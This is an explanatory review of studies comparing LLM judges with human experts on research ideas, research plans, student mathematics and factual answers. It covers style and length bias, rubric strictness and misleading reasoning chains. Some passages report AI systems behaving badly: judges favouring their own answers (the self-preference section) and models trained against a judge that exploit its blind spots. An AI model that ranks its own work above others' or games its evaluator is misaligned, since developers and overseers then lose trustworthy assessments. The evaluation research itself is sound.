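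The judges matched the experts on only 22% to 40% of the pairs, mainly because the two groups tended to favor opposite verdicts. Given how often each rater chose each verdict, chance alone would produce 19% to 36% agreement, so the kappas are only 0.03 to 0.06. The two experts agreed with each other on 60% of pairs, compared with 49% expected by chance. Their kappa of about 0.21 isn't clearly above zero with 50 pairs. The study shows that the judges and experts differ in overall preference, but it provides little evidence on whether a judge, or even a second expert, can identify which particular questions are less obvious.

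### Does narrowness explain the difference?

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and read like small modifications of a background paper. An invented example is "Does this method still work on the second dataset if we remove its filtering step?" A broader question would be "When does filtering training data make a model less reliable?" The narrow question may well be new, but its answer would matter to few people.

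Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges how closely each question was tied to a single source. Gemini judged the authors' question less closely tied in 82% of the 50 pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. The judges could apparently recognise narrowness when asked about it, but their novelty scores didn't reflect it the way the experts' scores did.

The paper also claims that these verdicts align strongly with the experts' views on non-obviousness. The verdicts matched the first expert on 72% and 76% of pairs and the second on 46% and 50%. But a rule that always picked the authors' question would have matched the first expert on 78% of pairs and the second on 56%. The agreement therefore comes from a shared overall preference for the authors' questions and isn't evidence that narrowness explains the experts' individual verdicts.

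An experiment with the prompt gives better evidence about the judges. Sinhahajari and colleagues removed restrictive instructions from the question-writing prompt and had Gemini 3.1 Pro try again. Its new questions were less source-bound, with the average score falling from 1.00 to 0.47 out of 3, the same as for the authors' questions. But Gemini, as the judge, rated the earlier, narrower questions as more novel, scoring them 2.39 versus 1.90 for originality and 1.81 versus 1.46 for non-obviousness. One possible reason is that a very specific question is unlikely to have appeared before in exactly that form.

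Two experts then compared 50 of the broader questions with the authors'. Both agreed that these questions were broader but still preferred the authors' on 62% and 56% of pairs, so narrowness can't be the whole explanation. The LLM judges' preference for the model's questions was weaker this time. Gemini chose them on 50% of pairs and the authors' on 22%, and DeepSeek was almost evenly split.

Wording may also contribute. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) found higher scores for abstracts that claim to be novel, though such papers may really be more novel. Embeddings don't capture what the experts noticed either. The authors' questions were slightly closer to the background papers in embedding similarity than GPT-5.5's were, although the experts found the authors' questions less narrow.

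*NovBench* (2026), which tests how well models assess the novelty of academic papers, also reports that current models have a limited understanding of novelty, and that models fine-tuned for the task often fail to follow instructions. Researchers who want to test a newer judge can use the October 2026 release of *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, an Allen Institute study that Wiggers (2026) announced in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* The release includes a benchmark, data and code for testing judges of novelty, and a pipeline that builds new test sets automatically. New test sets are useful because an idea stops being novel once someone publishes it.

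### Research plans

A research plan is easier to judge in one respect, because the goal is fixed and the expert only has to decide how well the plan would achieve it. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write research plans. They took the goals from published papers, and a language model wrote a ten-item rubric for each goal. To check whether training had helped, they recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and the trained model for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair and had 45 minutes for each assessment.

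The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the original twice. Three judges from 2025 then compared the same plans:

| Judge | Matches the expert majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

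The margins of error, 9 to 11 points, are too wide to show whether GPT-5-Thinking or Gemini has the higher matching rate. A majority vote of the three judges did no better than the best single judge, because Claude's verdicts matched the experts' about as often as random guesses would.

The matching rates are inflated because the experts so often preferred the same model. If each expert independently chose the trained model's plan 70% of the time, it would win the majority vote on about 78% of goals. A rule that always picked that plan would then match the majority as often as GPT-5-Thinking did. But the rule's kappa would be zero, while GPT-5-Thinking's was 0.44, so GPT-5-Thinking did identify some of the goals on which the experts preferred the original plan.

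The same problem affects the results for single criteria. Goel and colleagues conclude that agreement is generally higher on more objective criteria, such as whether a plan meets the stated requirements. Claude matched the experts on 78.0% of verdicts on that criterion, but its kappa was −0.09. It matched them on only 64.1% of verdicts about which plan was clearer to carry out, a supposedly subjective question, but its kappa was higher, at 0.22.

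The choice of judge would matter even more outside machine learning, where the study had no experts. For medical goals, GPT-5-Thinking preferred the plans of the model trained on medical papers in 60.7% of comparisons, Gemini in 69.1% and Claude in 28.5%. A developer relying on Claude's comparisons would have concluded that training made the plans worse.

Training a model against a judge can also worsen the flaws that the judge misses. During training, a copy of the original model graded the plans. Its grades for efficiency in cost and effort rose, while Claude's grades on the same criterion fell. The experts agreed with Claude. They preferred the trained model's plans 72.5% of the time for soundness, but only 36.4% of the time for feasibility, which included avoiding needless complexity.

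### Why judges are lenient in one study and strict in another

Experts and judges also checked the plans against the rubrics, and here the judges were much stricter. When most experts marked an item as satisfied, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. When most experts marked it as not satisfied, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. From these rates and the overall agreement, we can work out what share of items each of them accepted:

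| Rater | Trained model's plans | Original model's plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | 84% | 78% | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 41% | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 25% | +4 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 25% | 18% | +8 |

The scoring rule probably explains much of the judge's strictness. For each item, the judge had to list any violations of seven general guidelines, which included giving specific details, justifying the approach and avoiding unnecessary cost, and the item counted as satisfied only if there were none. If a plan had an 80% chance of meeting each guideline, independently of the others, it would meet all seven only 21% of the time. The experts, by contrast, tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it at all.

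The hypothesis study used no such rule. Its judges gave one overall score per dimension, and a 5 meant a middling idea on the novelty and probability scales. A fluent hypothesis with no obvious flaw could easily get a 6 or 7. Goel and colleagues saw similar leniency in smaller models that graded rubric items directly. Telling these models to list a plan's weaknesses first made them stricter and brought their grades closer to those of larger judges.

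The kind of evidence a question requires may also matter. An idea seems novel until the judge finds an earlier version of it, so a judge with incomplete knowledge will tend to be too generous. By contrast, a plan must contain something that satisfies a rubric item, so a missing detail counts against it. This is an inference from comparing the studies, none of which tested it, and it doesn't fit every case. In Hwang and colleagues' check of citations, the judge had to find support in the source but still accepted most of the disputed claims.

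A judge that is equally strict with every system still ranks them correctly, but the table shows that equal strictness can't be assumed. GPT-5-Thinking accepted far fewer items than the experts but preserved the trained model's lead, while Gemini accepted the most of the three judges and did not. Yet when Gemini compared whole plans on the full set of machine-learning goals, it chose the trained model's 80% of the time. Claude gave the trained model a lead on the rubrics but chose its plans in only 51.8% of direct comparisons. Checking a judge against experts in one format is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

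## Experiments that change the style and keep the science fixed

Hou and colleagues' analysis of the SciArena votes couldn't show that length itself sways a judge, because statistical adjustment only removes the effect of measured features. Researchers can test this directly by rewriting the same idea in a different style and checking whether the judge's score changes.

### Why one rewrite isn't enough

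Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked out what such an experiment has to compare. They studied reward models, but the same reasoning holds for LLM judges. The effect of a style on the score is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(Y_1) - R(Y_0)]$$

where $Y_1$ is a text in that style, $Y_0$ the same text without it, $R$ the score, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over many texts. The two versions must match in every other respect, which existing texts rarely do. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, a model that only penalises typos will seem to prefer positive reviews.

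A language model can write the missing version, but it tends to make changes it wasn't asked to make. When GPT-4o makes a negative review positive, it also corrects the typos, so the change in score includes the effect of the corrections. Reber and colleagues therefore have the model turn the review positive, then turn that rewrite negative again, and they compare the two rewrites, both of which lack typos. This works if the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and if those changes add the same amount to the score whatever the style.

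### Fifteen versions of each idea

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduces SciStyleBench, a benchmark built from controlled rewrites of research ideas. The 600 ideas come from papers at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and cover fields from computer science to biology and economics. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each idea in 14 ways, giving 15 versions including the original.

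The neutral versions are the original, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric. Five versions change only the style. One is verbose, one is visionary, one is overconfident, one stresses the idea's novelty and one stresses its practical use. Three change the substance. The hollow version keeps persuasive wording but loses the supporting detail, the flawed version has a logical weakness, and the enriched version adds information. The remaining four are mixtures, such as a hollow idea in visionary language.

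Here is how a judge might score some versions of one idea (the idea and the scores are invented):

| Version | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Train a model to reconstruct vibration recordings from sound bridges, then flag bridges whose recordings it reconstructs badly | 6 |
| Paraphrase | The same method in other words | 6 |
| Verbose | The same method at three times the length | 7 |
| Overconfident | The same method, which "will find all damage" | 5 |
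| Enriched | The same method plus a correction for temperature, which also affects vibration | 7 |
| Hollow | "Powerful AI will transform bridge safety", with no method | 5 |
| Flawed | Train the model on damaged bridges, so that it flags the sound ones | 6 |
| Visionary and hollow | The hollow version as the start of a new era in engineering | 7 |
| Confident and flawed | The flawed version with a promise that it can't fail | 5 |

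Ji and colleagues use three measures. The Style Bias Index is how far the score moves when only the style changes. Their formula subtracts the plain version's score from both the styled version's and the paraphrase's, but the plain score cancels, leaving

$$\text{SBI} = \text{mean of } |J(\text{styled}) - J(\text{paraphrase})|$$

where $J$ is the judge's score. The mean covers all ideas and five dimensions: novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The paraphrase does a similar job to Reber and colleagues' second rewrite, since DeepSeek-V3 has reworded both texts. In the example, the verbose and overconfident versions each differ from the paraphrase by one point, so the index is 1.

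The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score. The pairs are enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed. The judge in the example gets only two of the three right because it gives the plain and flawed versions the same score, and the benchmark counts ties as failures.

The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain prose outscores a weak idea in polished prose. In the example, the plain version outscores the confident but flawed version and scores below the visionary but hollow one, so the rate is 0.5.

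The judges scored every version in three settings: without any literature, with a fixed list of papers from the field, and with a list of the 50 papers most relevant to the idea. The lists contained only titles and abstracts.

### How the judges scored the versions

The table shows each general-purpose judge's results without any special help, averaged over the three settings:

| Judge | Score change from style | Recognition of better substance | Wins for plain good ideas |
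|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |

Counting ties as errors can make a judge look worse than it is, as with Bao and colleagues' hypotheses, so an average recognition rate of 0.504 does not necessarily mean the judges were guessing. The rate also varied widely between models, from 0.02 for Llama to 0.86 for Qwen3.5-4B in the setting without literature.

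The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model probably did worse than the 4-billion one because it gave many versions the same score. Its scores changed least with style, but when a judge gives most versions the same score, its scores also change little with substance. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write peer reviews, is an extreme case. With the fixed list of papers, its scores changed by only 0.078 with style, and both of its other rates were exactly zero.

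The same pattern appears when the judges are given the 50 most relevant papers. The average score change caused by style fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but recognition of better substance also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. The papers seem to have made the judges' scores more uniform without making them more accurate.

The rates are less precise than the paper suggests. They are all multiples of 0.01, and the published standard errors equal $p(1-p)/100$, which is the square of the standard error for a rate $p$ based on 100 comparisons. Each rate therefore seems to come from 100 comparisons, with a margin of error of up to ten points instead of the half point implied by the published figures. The differences between Llama and the other judges are still far too large to be due to chance.

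### Did style really win?

The paper's title is stronger than its averages support. The Style Bias Index ignores direction, so a judge that marks down hype by one point gets the same index as one that rewards it by one point. Random variation also raises the index. If a judge's scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of half a point, two of its scores will differ by 0.56 on average, almost exactly the 0.566 that Ji and colleagues report. Comparing two paraphrases of the same idea would show how much of the index is noise.

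Some of the change in scores is also justified. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.185 points on average, and a rewrite in inflated prose is often less clear. Without clarity, the average change would be about 0.41 points. Feasibility scores changed the second most, by 0.702 points, which is harder to justify because the method is the same in both versions.

In nine of the twelve combinations of judge and setting, plain good ideas beat polished weak ones more often than the general recognition rate would suggest. If polish made weak ideas more convincing, the plain good ideas should have won less often. Because the two rates use partly different pairs, this only hints that most of these judges were not easily impressed by grand language. Llama, however, was easily impressed. Without literature, it scored the plain good idea above the polished weak one in 1% of pairs. Ties are unlikely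 to explain the other 99%, because its scores changed so much with style.

Style also affected which ideas made a shortlist. Ji and colleagues put all 600 ideas in the same style and ranked them again. Compared with the plain ranking, about 5% of the top five changed, as did about 16% of the top 30, or roughly five ideas. A real pool would mix styles, which could change the rankings more.

Two people checked whether the style rewrites had kept the science intact. In a breakdown of 240 pairs, they found the same substance in 92.5% and the same quality in 89.7%. The rewrites with the most hype did worst, at 87.5% and 82.5%, so real changes in content may explain some of the LLM judges' reactions. The check didn't cover the hollow, flawed and enriched versions, whose ranking depends on DeepSeek-V3 having followed its instructions.

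Most of the judges were small, and none was a leading commercial model. The results are a good reason to test a judge with rewrites before using it, but they are a poor estimate of how a late-2026 frontier model would perform.

### Telling the judge about style

Asking a judge to be careful about style is the cheapest remedy. Ji and colleagues prompted the judges to consider how style might be influencing them before giving a score. They also tried adding a note to the prompt that described the style of each idea, written either by a strong language model or by a detector they had trained for the purpose. Averaged over the same four judges and three settings, the results were:

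| Help for the judge | Score change from style | Recognition of better substance | Wins for plain good ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Note from a language model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Note from the trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The prompt's effect varied by judge. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's recognition of better substance from 0.46 to 0.73, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.80 to 0.75. With Qwen3.5-4B as judge, the win rate of good ideas written plainly also fell, from 0.90 to 0.77. A general warning doesn't specify which features of a text are only style. Hou and colleagues' instruction to disregard length had even less effect.

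Notes from the language model made the judges overcorrect. With these notes, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the plainly written good idea every time, but its recognition of better substance dropped from 0.80 to 0.50. The win rate can't detect this mistake because the weak idea in each pair is always the polished one, so a judge that marked down polish without evaluating the science would get a perfect win rate.

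The trained detector is a small add-on to Qwen3.5-4B. It reads an idea and outputs the type of style, how far it departs from neutral writing, and an instruction such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. The judge itself stays unchanged. Ji and colleagues first trained the detector on 2,000 examples with Qwen3.5-27B as the teacher. They then adjusted it by minimising

$$\text{KL}(P_T \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_y P_T(y)\log\frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}$$

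where $P_T(y)$ is the probability that a judge gives the evaluation $y$ after reading an ideal note, and $P_S(y)$ the probability after reading the detector's note. The sum is zero when the two notes lead to the same evaluations. This second stage changed little for Qwen3.5-4B, the only judge on which they tested it separately. Recognition was 0.893 before it and 0.890 after it.

The rise in recognition from 0.504 to 0.759 is the best evidence for the detector. The win rate of 0.899 is weaker evidence, because part of it may come from a penalty on polish. With the detector, the average score change from style fell for the two smallest judges but rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The detector may work largely by getting judges to use more of the scale, which breaks ties. It was also trained on the same kinds of rewrites that the benchmark uses,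 so a fair test would need ideas written by humans or a different model.

### Length

Length is easier to isolate than confidence or vision, because an experiment can keep a long answer as it is and change the question. *The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) compared 71 human experts with six LLMs as judges of clinical answers. The LLMs' scores correlated with an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not. To test whether long answers scored well because of their content, the researchers shuffled the answers so that each one appeared under the wrong question. Scores for short answers fell, as they should, but long answers kept their scores despite no longer answering the question.

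A second experiment changed the judge's internal processing instead of the text. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that separates wordy answers from brief ones, then push the hidden states along it, which is called steering, and see whether the score changes. Using this method, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues found that verbosity was a major cause of the LLMs' preference for AI-written answers. Unlike rewriting, steering leaves the text identical, but steering for wordiness may also change how the model represents related properties such as detail.

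How much length matters depends on the judge. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers about global health, measured how the odds of a higher score change when an answer is one standard deviation longer:

| Evaluator | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 |
| People | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 |
| Claude | 2.57 |
| Gemini | 3.38 |

If the chance of a higher score starts at 50%, the extra length raises it to about 55% for people and GPT-5, and to 77% for Gemini. The judges also penalized irrelevant content less than missing content. People in this study responded to length, unlike the experts in *The Unreliable Judges*. Researchers' sensitivity to length likewise differed between SciArena and ResearchQA.

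In a 2026 comparison of judges, Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias (below 0.011 throughout) using one prompt with a single rubric for pairwise comparison. The result may not carry over to scores for long scientific answers, but it shows that LLM judges don't inevitably prefer longer answers.

Longer answers can also be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a judge's preference into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Only information mass depends on length. Adding a relevant drug interaction makes an answer both longer and better, so a correction that removes all credit for length would penalize the improvement. The shuffled answers avoid this problem because information about the wrong question has no value to the person asking.

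### Self-preference

The LLMs in *The Unreliable Judges* strongly preferred AI-written answers, although neither they nor the experts could reliably tell which answers came from an AI. The LLMs' preference for longer answers explains much of this, but it doesn't explain why a judge would favour its own answers over those of other models.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. Self-preference is the difference

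$$\text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the model's own judge}$$

so a model gets no credit for writing good answers, only for ranking them higher than the others do.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect was smallest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.32 places, and largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. We can infer from Sol's win rate that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. A developer who used only Sol as a judge would think it was one of the best of the eight models, although the other judges put it in the middle.

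Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. The other judges already ranked them at about 2.0, so the largest possible gain was about one place. Average ranks therefore understate self-preference in the strongest models, whose answers have little room to move up.

Hiding the models' names makes almost no difference to the judges' self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, self-preference fell by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric on 100 questions didn't reduce it. The judges must be responding to something in the answers themselves, such as the style or the choice of evidence. Length is an unlikely explanation. Doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places, but the judges showed less self-preference on their longer answers to these questions.

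A more benign explanation is that each model writes and judges by the same standard. A model whose standard requires exact doses will include them in its own answers and reward them in others. If physicians agreed with that standard, its judgments would be right and those of the other seven judges wrong. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their physician review, so we don't yet know how much of the 1.22-place disagreement between judges is error.

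Clear criteria may leave less room for such differences. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports little or no self-preference in four models tested on revising text to meet verifiable instructions. But Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective yes-or-no criteria. For hypotheses and research plans, where the criteria are looser, it is safer to use judges from several companies and report each one's results separately.

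### Explicit structure

Models also differ from experts in how much they value explicit reasoning. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026), presented at ICLR, compared two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of documents. The baseline used a single prompt. The other method, a scaffold, used a series of structured prompts telling the model to uncover hidden assumptions, look for gaps, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions. The 758 documents came from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

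Every judge preferred the scaffolded analyses. Depending on the field, their scores were higher by 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2, and 7.6% to 26.9% with GLM-5. The rubric didn't create this preference, because judges from two model families still chose the scaffolded version in 96.2% of comparisons without scoring criteria.

Four experts compared the analyses without knowing which version was which. Two preferred the baseline for being concrete and careful with facts, one preferred the scaffolded version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The judges scored the scaffolded analyses furthest above the baseline for identifying unstated assumptions, but the experts who preferred the baseline thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. For instance, a judge might credit an analysis of hand surgery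 papers for pointing out that they all assume patients will attend physiotherapy, which a hand surgeon would already know.

That explanation is plausible and would also apply to literature reviews. But the experiment changed the content along with the structure, so it can't show that the judges were responding to presentation. Four experts are also too few to estimate what most specialists would prefer. And a statement that bores a surgeon may be useful to a medical student, in which case the judges and the surgeons are judging for different readers.

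### Experts respond to style too

Experts don't ignore style, so a judge could match them perfectly without ignoring it either. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) ran this kind of experiment on human experts, using 30 papers by economics PhD students. Two professional editors spent a total of about six hours making each paper easier to read, and the students checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. They didn't know about the editing, and none of them saw both versions of the same paper.

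The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, an edited paper would get a higher rating than an equally good unedited one about 56% of the time. This effect is modest, and close to the effect of length on people in the global health study.

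SciStyleBench's two annotators compared a rewrite with its source, so they could see that the idea was the same. The economists saw only one version, as a judge does when it scores a single idea, and their ratings differed between versions. An expert who read only the visionary version of an idea might also give it a different score than they would give the plain version, so zero score change is the wrong target for a judge meant to predict experts.

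Some of the economists' reaction was probably reasonable. They spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, and a clear introduction lets a reader find the contribution in that time. Feld and colleagues also cite an experiment in which undergraduates understood abstracts better after the writing was improved. An LLM judge can read the whole paper even if it is badly written, so it has less reason to let readability affect its score for rigour. But if the text is meant for people, clarity should be scored separately.

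Style can also be a useful clue to scientific quality, because careful researchers may tend to write careful papers. A judge that rewards good prose could therefore match expert preferences on ordinary submissions and still fail on SciStyleBench, where the rewrites are designed to break the link between prose and quality. Style stops being a useful clue once a language model can easily polish any idea, or once developers train a model to score well with the judge.

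None of these experiments had experts and LLM judges score the same rewrites one version at a time. Doing so would show how much more style affects the judges' scores than the experts', and it is this extra sensitivity that widens the gap between them.

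## Tests with known errors: whether judges notice unsound or ungrounded reasoning

A judge that overlooks a known error in an answer has made a mistake, whereas a judge's disagreement with an expert's vote may be a matter of taste. SciStyleBench's flawed variants test judges on known errors, and the studies below do the same with mathematics, factual questions and scientific summaries.

A fair test also has to count false alarms, since a judge that rejects everything catches every error. Suppose a share $c$ of the answers is correct, the judge accepts a share $m$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $f$ of the right ones. Its agreement with the truth is then

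$$c(1-f) + (1-c)(1-m)$$

If 94% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer scores 94% without detecting any errors. The miss rate $m$ and the false alarm rate $f$ are therefore more informative than overall agreement.

Knowing the error doesn't always determine the score, because judges and experts can both notice a mistake and still disagree about how many points to deduct for it.

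### Grading real students' mathematics

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 224 handwritten exam solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as sequences and derivatives. The judge received the problem, a transcription of the student's work, and a reference solution showing how many points a student has earned by each step. It had to give the same score as the expert grader.

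For comparison, seven fairly small language models wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems, and experts graded them the same way. The two sets had a similar spread of good and bad solutions.

| Judge | Same score as expert: students / models | Off by two or more points: students / models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 37.7% / 67.6% | 28.7% / 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (2026) | 37.9% / 57.8% | 26.3% / 17.4% |
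| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 33.9% / 51.6% | 41.1% / 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 25.9% / 37.4% | 48.7% / 43.4% |

An exact match is a strict standard when a problem is worth around 14 points, but people can usually meet it. A second grader scored 50 of the student solutions blind, matching the first grader's score 82% of the time and never differing by two points or more. Disagreement between human graders therefore explains little of the LLM judges' error.

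The judges often identified the mistake in their written comments. In one solution, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, then solved the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini called this a major error but still awarded 11 points out of 14, because the later steps followed logically from the wrong function. The expert gave 2. In another case, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before concluding that it was geometric. Gemini noted the missing proof but deducted only one point for it, and awarded 10 points in total, while the expert gave 5.

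Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 cases in which Gemini was off by two or more points into three groups. In 26, the disagreement was about how many points to deduct for a calculation error. In 20, Gemini was too lenient about a gap in the logic, and in 18 the disagreement was about skipped steps or non-standard presentation. Many of these are differences in weighting, which a test with known errors was supposed to rule out. They still count as failures because the judge had the scoring scheme, but they don't show that it couldn't follow the mathematics.

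The instructions may have made the judges more lenient. Mao and colleagues told the judges to focus on understanding rather than formatting and to credit correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better, while the experts deducted points for steps that students left out. They also tried having the judge complete the student's unfinished argument before scoring, verifying each step first, and taking a vote among several runs. None of these three methods reduced the large errors, but none spelled out the experts' stricter rules either. Showing the judge two graded solutions to the same problem conveys those rules indirectly, but Gemini and Qwen still had less than 40% exact agreement on student work.

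### Why rewriting the solutions didn't help

Students write less tidily than language models, so style could explain why judges grade their work less accurately. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 student solutions on which Gemini's score had differed from the expert's by at least two points. They had each one rewritten in textbook style, with labelled steps and formal wording, but kept every error and omission. Gemini was still off by at least two points on 64 of them (88.9%) and matched the expert exactly on only two.

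Even the eight improvements may have had nothing to do with style. The test included only solutions that Gemini had graded badly, and some of those scores would probably have moved closer to the expert's if Gemini had graded the same text again. Regrading the unedited solutions would have shown how many. The result is good evidence that untidy writing wasn't the main problem, at least for this judge.

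Mao and colleagues suggest that students' errors are harder to grade because they are less predictable. They measured this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by asking how strongly it expected the next step of a flawed solution:

$$\text{LL} = \max_{t \,\in\, \text{next step}} p(t \mid \text{steps so far})$$

Here $t$ is a token (a word or piece of a word), and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The measure averaged 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for models' errors, and two other small models gave similar results. Rewriting the students' steps in a standard style lowered the measure further, to 0.06.

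This shows that the students' errors are unusual, but not that being unusual causes bad grading. A better test would check whether the judge does worst on the most surprising of the students' solutions. Part of the contrast also comes from how the comparison set was built, because the same seven models each answered every problem two or three times and their errors were bound to resemble one another.

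A simpler explanation fits the 64 cases. The prompt for the model-written solutions asked for clear reasoning and all necessary calculations, so the judge rarely had to decide how much credit to take off for a missing step. Students skip steps, and Gemini was often too generous when they did. If this is right, judges should also do badly on a researcher's terse proof sketch, and asking the author to fill in the steps should help more than rewriting the text. The study didn't test either prediction.

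### When a chain of reasoning helps and when it misleads

A judge might find more errors if it could see the reasoning behind an answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this on short factual questions and mathematics problems in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Each judge assessed an answer first without and then with the reasoning chain, the step-by-step text that the answering model wrote before giving its answer.

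One question was about the identity of the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The reasoning chain starts with the wrong album for the song and ends with a wrong name, stated confidently. The story is coherent, so a judge has reason to distrust the answer only if it recognizes the album error.

Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, which makes them hard to compare across datasets. The table converts their figures for 500 factual questions into miss rates and false alarm rates. In each cell, the first number is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its chain.

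| Judge | Author of the answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Qwen3-8B | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | Qwen3-8B | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Qwen3-8B | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23% → 91% | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 6% → 3% |
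| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% → 94% | 22% → 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% |

When shown reasoning chains from the small Qwen3-8B, the weakest judge accepted far more wrong answers, while Claude and DeepSeek accepted far fewer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning as evidence. Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but mainly because it rejected more answers and only 23% of the answers were right. By the formula above, if half of the answers had been right, the chains would have lowered Claude's agreement from 81% to 74%, and GPT-4o's slightly. Of the three strong judges, only DeepSeek would still have improved, from 73% to 76%.

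The chains from DeepSeek-V3.1 misled every judge. Claude's agreement fell from 90.0% to 55.8%, as it accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, though they didn't isolate the cause. As models get better at arguing, their arguments may become less useful for judging whether their answers are right.

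A high share of right answers can hide the same problem. Qwen3-8B got 94% of the answers right on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When the same model judged those answers, the chains raised its agreement with the truth from 75.2% to 94.6%, but they also raised the number of wrong answers it accepted from 12 to 26 out of 30.

### What the judges respond to in a chain

Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning chains, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, and left the answers unchanged. With these statements at the start of the chain, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers, down from 48.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0%, down from 24.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, and DeepSeek nearly all of them. The same statements reduced acceptance less at the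 end of the chain, where GPT-4o still accepted 39.2%.

Making the inserted statements false had a smaller effect, and not always in the expected direction. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell to 7.8% in one version with several false statements, but in the most heavily altered version it was 23.4%, higher than when every statement was true. The judges in this experiment seem to have reacted more to incoherent reasoning than to false statements.

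Whether a judge is wrong to overlook bad reasoning depends on the task. A bad argument can still reach the right answer to a factual question, so the judge shouldn't reject the answer just because the argument is odd. But in a proof or a research plan, the judge has to assess the argument too, so an irrelevant opening is a defect.

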